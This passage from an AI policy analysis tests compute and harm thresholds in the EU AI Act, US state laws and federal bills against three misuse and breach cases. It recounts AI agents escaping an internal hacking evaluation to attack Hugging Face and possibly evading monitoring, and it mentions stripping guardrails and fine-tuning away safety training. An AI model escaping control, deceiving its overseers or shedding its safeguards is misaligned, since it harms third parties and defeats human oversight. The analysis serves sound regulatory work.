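Anthropic's draft is the hardest to check because the company shared it privately. The harm definition in the table comes from a Politico report that CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises. The money test comes from a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, as Baker Botts explains, and the draft may differ.

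### What "and" and "or" do to the size filter

A laboratory could spend $2 billion a year on AI research for three years and train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP without selling anything. This is plausible, because several start-ups have raised large sums before they had a product.

The laboratory has the full duties under the EU Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because compute alone is enough to trigger them. Under the three state laws it is a frontier developer, but the stricter duties don't apply because it has no revenue. The result is similar under the FRONTIER Act, because the laboratory passes the $1 billion spending test but fails the $50 million revenue test, and the bill requires both. It would have to publish a report when it released a model and tell the government about serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a published safety framework or an annual audit. The Kill Switch Act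 wouldn't apply. Under Anthropic's framework the laboratory would have the full duties, because spending alone satisfies the financial test.

The type of revenue matters too. California counts everything a company and its affiliates earn, so a firm that earns its money from advertising easily meets the threshold. The Kill Switch Act counts only revenue from the AI technology, and it applies only to a company that offers the technology through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism." A developer that posts its weights for free download probably meets neither condition, so it could spend far more than $100 million training a model and still fall outside the bill.

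As computing gets cheaper, the Kill Switch Act's dollar threshold also rises in FLOP terms, so it covers only larger and larger models, whereas a fixed FLOP threshold covers cheaper and cheaper ones. At the 2024 rental price behind the earlier estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, the same $100 million buys nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026.

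The EU trigger is the most flexible of the eight. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it lets the European Commission give a smaller one the same status if its capabilities or impact match those of the largest models. The Commission weighs factors such as the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users, and a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a large reach. A provider can contest the designation. The Commission can't designate a model that does only one job, however harmful, because the power covers only general-purpose models.

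### The harm filter

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as its sponsors introduced it in the U.S. Congress, has the fullest version of the harm filter. Its central term is "catastrophic risk," and a case has to meet four conditions to count:

1. **Source.** A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model must "materially contribute" to the harm. A model below 10^26 FLOP fails here, so the size filter also operates inside the harm filter.
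2. **Scale.** The risk must be of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.
3. **One event.** The harm must arise from a single incident.
4. **Kind.** The model must do one of three things. It can provide help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It can act with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it can evade the control of its developer or user.

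The definition excludes lawful federal activity, harm to which the model made no material contribution, and information that anyone could get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model." Under the last exclusion, a model's answer doesn't count if a library book contains the same instructions, but it does count if the only other source is another chatbot.

Small models complicate this last rule. The exclusion rightly ignores what other foundation models provide, but the condition about weapons doesn't. It covers "assistance that is not publicly available," and help from a free 8-billion-parameter model is arguably publicly available. As small open-weight models improve, a frontier developer could use that wording to argue that its own model's help no longer counts. California's law avoids the problem because its condition is "expert-level assistance," which doesn't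 depend on who else provides it.

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act use the term "critical safety incident" for events that have already happened, as distinct from "catastrophic risk," which is a forecast. In California, loss of control of a frontier model is an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" without requiring injury or defining the phrase. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

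The other two bills have looser harm requirements. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sets no minimum for deaths or dollar damage in an "adverse AI incident", and a risk of weaponization by a foreign terrorist organization is enough to qualify. The Kill Switch Act sets minimums for unintended harm, with a dollar figure one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but none for loss of control.

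### Three cases

The next table shows where three cases fail. "Size" includes any money test, and where a case fails both filters the cell lists both.

| Instrument | $25 million deepfake fraud | Attack planned with an altered Llama 3.1 8B | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Size | Size, unless the Commission designates the model | Passes size for released models; harm is arguable |
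| California, New York, Illinois | Size and harm | Size and harm | Passes size; fails harm in California |
| FRONTIER Act | Size and harm | Size and harm | Passes both for reporting; an emergency order is arguable |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Size and harm | Size; harm is arguable | Probably fails both |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Size and harm | Size only | Passes both, but the bill has no standing reporting duty |
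| Anthropic's draft | Size and harm | Size and harm | Passes size; harm probably too small to halt a model |

The entries for the Hugging Face breach assume that the OpenAI models involved took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

#### The deepfake fraud

Nobody has named the software behind the Arup call, so two versions of the case are worth testing. In the first, the fraudsters used inswapper. The American and EU definitions would not cover it because it is a single-purpose model, so its training compute would be irrelevant.

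If the faces had come from a frontier model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and run by a company with billions in revenue, the case would pass the size filter but still fall outside the FRONTIER Act. The $25 million loss is one-fortieth of the Act's $1 billion threshold. The Act covers theft by false pretence only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and people ran the Arup scheme. Losses from similar frauds can't be added together, because the damage must come from one incident. Even the FBI's $893 million total for all AI-related complaints is below $1 billion.

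The Kill Switch Act comes closest, because its minimum loss is $100 million and it covers conduct "unintended by a developer or operator." Read literally, it could cover a large enough fraud by a customer of a hosted model, since the company behind the model wouldn't have intended the fraud, although the bill is plainly about systems that malfunction. The Arup loss was a quarter of the minimum.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors deliberately left this kind of crime to other laws. The bill preserves states' power to regulate people who use AI, including through criminal, privacy and consumer-protection law, and to protect minors from sexually explicit AI content. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill's override of state law is aimed at closely related frontier-safety statutes, and it names those of California, New York and Illinois.

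#### The attack planned with an altered open-weight model

Suppose a man downloads a copy of Llama 3.1 8B without guardrails, uses it to plan a car bombing and kills a dozen people. The model was trained with about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below every compute threshold. Meta's revenue makes no difference, because both the compute test and the revenue test must be met. Meta may be a frontier developer because of other models, but its duties after an incident concern its frontier models, and this isn't one of them.

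Removing the guardrails doesn't bring the case any closer to these triggers. California and the FRONTIER Act both count later fine-tuning towards a model's total training compute, but removing the guardrails adds almost nothing to it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider in the EU if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 8B, that would be 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Stripping out refusals takes a few minutes and uses far less compute than that.

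The Commission's power to designate a model is the only way around the compute threshold in any law now in force. To use it here, the Commission would have to show that an 8-billion-parameter model matches the capabilities or impact of the largest models. It might be able to argue that the model has wide reach because so many people have downloaded it, but download pages don't register business users. Even if the designation succeeded, the duties would fall on Meta, which can't recall the model.

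The car bomb also fails the FRONTIER Act's harm filter, and would still fail it if 60 people had died. A conventional explosive isn't a listed weapon. The model didn't act on its own or evade its user's control, since it gave him what he asked for. The same attack with a nerve agent would involve a listed weapon, but the developer would then cite GNET's finding to argue that the instructions were available elsewhere.

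It is less clear whether the incident meets the Kill Switch Act's harm requirement, because the bomb kills a dozen people and the minimum is 10. The bill covers conduct "unintended by a developer or operator." Read literally, this requires only that Meta didn't intend the attack. But the man who ran the model was arguably its operator, and he did intend it. Either way, the model is too small for the bill to cover, because its training used only about $500,000 of computing at the 2024 rental price.

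Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, by contrast, the case might pass the harm filter. If the man acted for a foreign terrorist organisation, the case shows the weaponization risk described in the bill's definition, which covers any "artificial intelligence system," large or small. But the bill's duties apply only to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, so Meta would have none for Llama 3.1 8B. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above the threshold must give the Department of Energy what it needs to evaluate the model, and can't release it, even as open source, unless they comply. The penalty is at least $1 million a day.

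One provision of the FRONTIER Act applies to small models. An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce against a frontier model would also cover any model made by altering that model's weights, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. A small model distilled from a suspended large one would therefore be covered, whatever its own training compute. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not bind a stranger running a modified copy on a laptop. Llama 3.1 8B is also not derived from any model under such an order.

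The sponsors of a separate Illinois bill, SB 3261, wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

#### The Hugging Face breach

The breach is the kind of event legislators wrote compute thresholds for, and it meets the size requirement in almost all current laws and bills. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). At least one of the other models was unreleased.

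Passing the size filter did not by itself entitle California to a report. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, so the loss of control wasn't a critical safety incident there, and nobody has reported damage near $1 billion. The incident might still qualify as deception if the messages that the supposedly isolated agents exchanged count as subverting the developer's monitoring. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. The state's case would be weak but not hopeless, because its lawyer would have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques and that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk, and METR's account of the agents' motives makes that harder. If the incident definitions in New York and Illinois follow California's as closely as the rest of those laws do, the result there would be the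 same from January.

The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report the incident, because loss of control counts under the bill even if no one is injured. The report would have been due within 72 hours of OpenAI reasonably believing that an incident had occurred. OpenAI identified its own agents on July 20 and announced the incident on July 21, two days before the deadline would have passed. The bill wouldn't have sped up the announcement, but it would have required specified information and made later silence or vagueness an offence with a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

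It is harder to say whether the incident would justify an emergency order, which requires the Secretary of Commerce to find a present or impending risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The agents attacked a site from which companies all over the world download models. A tampered file there could spread widely, but no one has shown that the agents aimed to spread one. The Secretary could act first on a preliminary determination, which lasts at most 45 days, but the attack had ended a week before OpenAI knew whose agents they were.

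The EU Act would place OpenAI's released models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP under systemic-risk duties, including the duty to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, and lawyers could argue about whether a break-in at a software platform qualifies. The duties may not cover the unreleased model. They apply to models on the EU market, and a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the Act) suggests that they may exclude a model used only for internal processes if it isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights in the EU.

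The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have covered OpenAI as a developer and the loss of control as an adverse incident. But as Biometric Update notes, the bill has no standing system for reporting incidents. It relies mainly on government testing before release, and a breach during a company's own tests of an unreleased model can happen before the government's tests begin. Anthropic's draft would in principle cover both the cyberattack and the escape. It requires developers to report major incidents, but the definition of "major" isn't public. To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that harm amounting to a billion dollars or 50 casualties was imminent.

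### Whether the Kill Switch Act covers the breach behind it

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and press coverage presented it as a response. The text on Lieu's website, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a drafting stamp of July 13, the last day of the attack and before Hugging Face had disclosed it. The breach gave the sponsors an occasion to introduce the bill, but they had evidently written most of it for other reasons, which may explain why it fits the event so badly.

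To decide whether it applies, a lawyer would work through four steps.

The trigger applies only to technology that cost more than $100 million in computing at current US cloud prices. OpenAI's largest models probably did, though the company would have to confirm it.

The bill applies only if OpenAI offers the technology to third parties. OpenAI offers ChatGPT and many models to customers, but no outsider had access to the unreleased model. The bill covers an "artificial intelligence system," a phrase broad enough that the department might treat the whole family of OpenAI models as one technology. If it treats each model separately, the unreleased one does not meet the third-party condition.

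The technology must have earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. A model released in the spring of 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so if the test applies to each model separately, every new model would be exempt until at least the January after its release. Those are the months when a developer knows least about how the model behaves. Treating the model family as one technology would avoid this result too. The sponsors probably intended that reading, but the text is ambiguous.

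The incident must have happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation," Roll Call reported. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) cites that statement and the third-party limit, and lists whether the bill applies to such an incident as an open question.

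The exclusion's phrase "other structured testing" makes it hard to argue that the incident falls outside the exclusion. The bill doesn't define the phrase or require such testing to be controlled, and an evaluation with a task, a scorer and about 1,200 agents is structured by any ordinary meaning of the word. There is a respectable argument that the exclusion doesn't apply, based on the bill's definition of red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment." The environment was no longer controlled once the agents were on Hugging Face's servers, so what they did there was arguably outside the test, even though it started inside one. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario repeats the exclusion, so treating the incident as one meets the same obstacle.

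The bill is probably best read as not covering the breach. A department that wanted to use it could argue otherwise, because "outside" might refer to the place where the harm occurred or to the activity that led to it, and a court could accept either reading. In California's law and the FRONTIER Act, the exception for tests applies only to deception that the test was designed to elicit, so the same breach is clearly a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act.

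The government could fix some of these gaps without Congress. The bill directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule, within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary must consider, among other factors, how developers make model weights available. A rule could therefore bring in unreleased models, new models with no revenue yet, and perhaps open-weight ones. But the Secretary can't redefine "covered incident", so only Congress could narrow the exclusion for structured testing. Unless it did, a company could still respond to a report like OpenAI's by arguing that the escape began in a test.

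## Finding out why the threshold missed the model, and whether lowering it would help

Inswapper and the altered Llama 3.1 8B both fall far below every compute threshold, possibly for different reasons, and the reason affects what a new law could do. Swapping a face, cloning a voice or faking a nude photograph is a narrow task that never needed a large model, and people were doing it with small models before any government had a compute threshold. Other abilities, such as turning a flaw in a web browser into a working attack, appeared first in the most expensive models and reached cheaper or downloadable ones later.

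If the misuse relied on a model trained for a narrow task, no compute threshold would have warned a regulator, because there was never a large training run to examine. If it relied on an ability that first appeared in a large model and later spread to smaller ones, a threshold could have covered the developer that reached it first. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between that first model and the imitations that need less compute a "critical period" and want governments to use it to prepare defences. After such an incident, it may turn out that the law covered the right developer but nobody used that time to prepare.

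To find out which explanation applies, a drafter can look for the earliest model of any size that did the same job well enough. DeepNude dates from 2019, a year before GPT-3, and its model took at most about 8 × 10^20 FLOP to train, so making fake nudes never required large-scale training. Fake faces are similar. Puri cites an experiment in which people spotted faces made by StyleGAN2, an image generator with fewer than a billion parameters, only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

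The ability to write phishing emails looks more like one that spread to smaller models. In a study that Puri cites, Claude 3.5, a leading commercial model in 2024, wrote phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Several open models with under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers they prefer. This isn't proof, because a model can win votes without being better at phishing.

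The car bombing may fit neither explanation. If the instructions were on the web before chatbots existed, the AI contributed little and the model's size doesn't help explain the attack.

### How an ability reaches smaller models

Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight model that PromptLock used. The two took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. The comparison implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year. Some of the gain came from better network designs, and probably more from better training data, such as carefully filtered web text and text that other models wrote. Cheaper chips add to the effect. Heim and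 Pilz report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Distillation can cut the compute much more abruptly. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's ability and used about 3 percent of the compute. But distillation only copies an ability that a larger model already has, so if a distilled model is behind an incident, a drafter can check whether the larger model was above the threshold.

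Quantization, the most common way to compress a model, lets it run on smaller hardware without changing its training compute. It stores each weight with fewer bits, which slightly reduces accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that developers now quantize their own models. When Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 models in February 2026, quantized versions and official instructions for running them locally were available too.

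The remaining route is to modify weights that are already public. Removing guardrails mostly unlocks abilities a model already has, while other modifications, such as further fine-tuning, can add new ones. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten hostile training examples and less than $0.20 worth of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, so the weakness isn't limited to open weights, although a company that sells fine-tuning can at least see what its customers are doing.

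Better algorithms and distillation also lower a model's official training compute. A developer who uses all four methods can produce a capable model that runs on a laptop and has official training compute hundreds of times below the American threshold.

### What Puri measured

Puri's paper for RAND tries to measure how much the model size needed for a given level of performance has fallen. He took more than 5,000 open language models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each one's scores on six benchmarks, including mathematics, science questions and following instructions. For each date, he recorded the 25th-percentile size of the models that beat a given average score. For a score of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year (the abstract says more than tenfold). It also fell a lot for the other scores he tried, which ranged from 30 to 50 percent; the best model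 on the leaderboard averaged 52 percent. The paper is from January 2026, but Puri consulted its sources in May 2025, so that year probably ended around then.

Making a model ten times smaller doesn't necessarily cut its training compute tenfold. If the developer also trains it on three times as much text, compute falls only about 3.3 times. In practice, the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight language models has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Puri also concedes that developers may train models to do well on benchmarks without making them more useful.

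He then asked how much computing an attacker would need to run such models, using four campaigns based on real cases.

| Simulated campaign | Real case behind it | What the models had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Ubiquiti, a network-equipment company that lost over $46 million in 2015 | About 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks or more |
| Sexual extortion | DeepNude, 2019 | About 100,000 fake images over one to three months |
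| Voice fraud | Phone scams with cloned voices | A live conversation, with each reply ready in one or two seconds |
| Disinformation | A network of 13,000 bots posting about Brexit | About 65,000 posts in two weeks |

Puri measured how many operations it took to generate each piece of text, image or speech on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip older than the A100. He ran the calculation many times with different model sizes and message lengths, and multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for work he had left out. Even at the upper estimates, ten V100s would be enough for any of the four campaigns, and he says they would cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay. A single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop could handle a large part of the estimated range for each campaign.

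The simulations show that an attacker can afford the computing, not that the attack would succeed. Puri says it isn't fully proven that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough. His simulated email fraud starts with the attackers already inside the company's email accounts, and getting in is arguably the hard part. The Ubiquiti thieves and the Brexit bots operated before capable language models existed, so a lack of written text wasn't stopping them.

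It also helps to see how far these quantities are from a legal threshold. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 7 billion parameters that writes 65,000 posts of 100 tokens uses

2 × (7 × 10^9) × 65,000 × 100 = 9.1 × 10^16 FLOP

This is about a billion times less than 10^26, and it's inference compute, so it wouldn't count anyway.

### How quickly an ability falls below a fixed threshold

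For an ability that spreads, a drafter can estimate how long a threshold will keep covering the developers who have it. Suppose the ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed to reproduce it falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it takes 10^26 / g^t. The ability falls to the EU's line of 10^25 when g^t = 10, which gives

t = ln 10 / ln g

With g = 6, this is 2.303 / 1.792, or about 1.3 years. If the ability appeared in December 2026, then from about spring 2028 developers could reproduce it without crossing the EU's threshold.

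Nobody knows g to within a factor of ten. The most cited figure is 3, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who used language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and others, puts many models on one scale of ability and estimates 6, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. The highest figure is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it draws a line through the models that reached it with the least training compute. The median of those lines gives 16, and an average weighted by the author's judgment gives 60. The author expects only about 20 for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

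*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses training experiments instead of comparing published models. Epoch AI estimates that its results amount to algorithmic progress of about 2.2× a year. The Epoch AI author, who worked on some of these estimates, guesses 10×, with a range of 2× to 50×.

The table applies the formula to each figure. The middle column of results uses the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP it took to train Llama 3.1 8B, and the last uses 10^22 FLOP, roughly what one A100 chip can do in a year.

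| g | Whose estimate | Years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | To Llama 3.1 8B's compute | To one A100 for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as Epoch AI converts it | 2.9 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.1 | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 10 | Epoch AI author's guess | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
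| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The first column of results is more trustworthy than the last. The formula assumes that g is the same every year and at every scale, but there is evidence that it varies with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that switching from an older network design to the transformer, which current language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If savings grow with the size of the run, a group that stays small benefits less than the headline figures suggest, and part of the apparently steady progress comes from developers training ever larger models. But those experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying them to 10^23 means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

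Epoch AI's guess of g = 10 is probably the most useful for drafting, because its author had seen all the other estimates and the arithmetic is easy, since the compute needed for a fixed ability falls tenfold each year. Legislation is slow by comparison. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has been in committee for 15 months, and even at g = 6 the compute needed has fallen about ninefold in that time.

### How far open-weight models are behind

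Most criminals will never train a model. They can wait until someone publishes one that does what they want, so what matters to them is how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

That delay is short. Epoch AI put it at about three months on average in October 2025, and later found an average of four months for January to May 2026. The gap in ability was about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does its own tests of hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. During most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested the newer GLM-5.3 and put it six to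 seven months behind on hacking.

These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers can't train for, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones. On that basis, a four-month gap would be closer to eight months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

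Few people own the hardware to run the leading open-weight models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. A gang that can rent servers therefore waits perhaps half a year for a new ability, and someone working alone at home waits up to a year.

When the developers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the fix is public for a while before users receive the update. Epoch AI has shown that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks that needed one click from the victim, for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. If criminals did this and the damage led to a new law, its drafters would be responding to an ability that closed models probably had half a year earlier, when a compute threshold could still have put a duty on someone.

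### What a lower threshold would cover

A legislator who hears that a model was too small for the law may well propose lowering the threshold. How many more developers this would affect depends on how many models are above each threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast these counts for the higher thresholds. They projected the total computing available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They then assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. When they applied the method to 2020 through 2023, the actual counts all fell within its 90 percent ranges.

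The next table lists their medians, with 90 percent ranges in brackets, alongside the incident models from earlier. The rental costs are the 2024 prices used before, scaled down.

| Threshold | Incident model that would be above it | Chip rental for one run | Number of models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | None of the identified misuse cases | $70 million | 24 by the end of 2026 (12–38); 81 by the end of 2028 (45–148) |
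| 10^25 | Possibly LameHug's Qwen model | $7 million | 77 by the end of 2026 (51–119); 165 by the end of 2028 (103–306) |
| 10^24 | LameHug's Qwen model | $700,000 | 19 in the 2023 count |
| 10^23 | Llama 3.1 8B | $70,000 | 54 in the 2023 count |
| 10^22 | Stable Diffusion v1 | $7,000 | No count |
| 10^20 | Possibly DeepNude | $70 | No count |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of models covered in 2028, which a regulator could probably manage, but covering Llama 3.1 8B would require a threshold below 10^24. To be sure of covering DeepNude, the threshold would have to be so low that a student could exceed it for less than the price of a textbook. The counts of covered models at these lower thresholds are also far too small, because Kumar and Manning used a database limited to models that are widely cited, widely used, expensive or otherwise important.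 They warn that their medians are probably underestimates for this reason, most of all for models far below the frontier. Gomes cites more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, although most of those are altered copies and other small experiments.

Puri concluded that no compute limit would stop attackers without affecting anyone else. By his estimates, each of five ordinary jobs needs more compute than any of the simulated attacks. These jobs include predicting the shapes of 559 proteins, transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre and training a system that recommends adverts.

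His figures don't support "every one". The disinformation campaign takes about 9 × 10^16 FLOP by the calculation above, whereas he gives 10^13 to 10^14 for the call centre and 10^14 to 10^15 for a company's phishing filter. The filter's figure also contains an arithmetic error, because he multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails by 100 tokens and gets 800,000 instead of 10 million. The protein predictions, at 10^17 to 10^18, and the advert system, at 10^18 to 10^19, do take more than the campaign. His conclusion still holds, because it requires only that a limit low enough to block the attacks would also block a lot of scientific and commercial work. Most of his numbers describe running a model, so they are more direct evidence against limits on access to chips than against a lower training threshold. The number of harmless models in the table is better evidence on training thresholds.

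Even a threshold low enough to include the incident models would do little about the incidents. It would change only the size filter, and the deepfake fraud would still fail the harm filter in most of the American texts. The original developers, such as InsightFace or Meta, would have to publish a safety plan about mass casualties, while the altered copies stayed on people's computers. Duties on the people who alter and host open models don't depend on where the threshold is.

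Lowering the threshold is better justified where an ability has spread. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain advanced AI, argues that the threshold must come down if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than it specifies. Its range for g is 3 to 60. The paper also accepts that the threshold can't keep coming down forever, because regulating by compute would no longer be feasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model. The last column of the earlier table gives rough estimates of how long that would take, from about two years to more than eleven.

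Lowering the threshold also works against the other reason for having one, which is to watch the newest and largest models. The compute used to train frontier models has grown by a factor of four to five a year. If two regulators both start at 10^26 and adjust for two years, one who wants to keep covering the same ability divides the threshold by 6 each year (g = 6) and ends up at about 3 × 10^24. The other, who wants to cover only the leading developers, multiplies it by 4.5 each year and ends up at about 2 × 10^27. These thresholds differ by a factor of about 700, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

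Kumar and Manning tested a version of the rising threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while a fixed threshold would cover a growing number. That would help a regulator with a fixed budget, but the rising threshold would move further above the models in the misuse cases every year.

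### Hooker's critique and the first-filter reply

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, thinks all this counts against compute thresholds in general. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls the current ones "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." Her main argument is that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, further training after the main run, and extra inference compute all make models more capable without adding much to the training-compute count. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can know that 10^26 is the right number. None of the governments that chose a number explained why they hadn't picked a larger or smaller one.

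She also argues that models far below the thresholds already cause known harms. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but models trained with much less than 10^25 FLOP do both too. When she wrote, no deployed model met the American threshold, and she took this as a sign that governments were regulating imagined future dangers while neglecting present ones. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) repeats much of this for policymakers and adds that developers might manipulate the compute count. Cohere sells language models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

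Some of her evidence compares large models with newer, smaller ones. She points out that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters. This is good evidence that abilities spread to smaller models, and it agrees with Puri's measurements. But it doesn't show that a small model can beat the largest models of its own year, which she would need to establish that new dangers are as likely to appear below the threshold as above it. Heim and Pilz expect the opposite. More efficient training lets small developers reach old abilities with less compute, but large developers use the same improvements to stay ahead. Heim and Pilz do allow for exceptions, such as specialised biological models that need little compute.

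The usual reply to Hooker is Heim and Koessler's argument that a threshold is only a first filter, and that later decisions should rest on tests of the model. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, defends this system by asking critics what they would use instead. If a regulator dropped the threshold and measured danger directly, every new model would need expensive tests, which start-ups could least afford. Checking a model's number of users or demonstrated impact would be cheaper, but possible only after release.

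This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a crude measure when the first filter errs by sending too many models to the tests, but a weaker one when the filter misses a dangerous model, since nobody then tests that model. Transformer concedes that compute thresholds are poorly suited to non-consensual sexual imagery, and it leaves open whether a threshold should rise over time to follow the frontier or fall to follow abilities as they spread.

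Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with a threshold set at a percentile of each year's models, and combining compute with other measures in an index of risk. The moving percentile would address her objection that any fixed number soon goes out of date, but it wouldn't help with these incidents, because it would rise as models grew. The index might help, but it would require measuring models' abilities, and Transformer's objection about the cost of testing small developers' models would apply again.

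Transformer's suggestion for models below the threshold has a similar problem. Some versions of California's SB 1047 also covered any model with abilities similar to those of a model at the compute threshold, and the article recommends a clause like that, though it calls this "a bit of a fudge." The clause would cover an 8-billion-parameter model as capable as an early 10^26 model, but the developer would have to test the model to find out whether the clause applied. One of the main reasons for having a threshold was to spare small developers the cost of that testing.

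## Deciding what the compute threshold is still needed for

A compute threshold does little to prevent face-swap fraud or a bombing planned on a laptop, and lowering it wouldn't help much. If legislators keep one, the main reason has to be the risk of losing control of AI systems. That reason is better than critics of thresholds tend to acknowledge, but it has weakened since 2023, and drafters who rely on it should know where it is weaker.

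### Why the trigger has to come before any harm

The argument runs like this:

1. The models most likely to get out of control are the most capable ones, because it takes skill to get past people who are monitoring a system and can switch it off.
2. The developer runs these models before anyone else does, and may never release some of them.
3. If one misbehaves inside the company, there may be no outside victim to report it.
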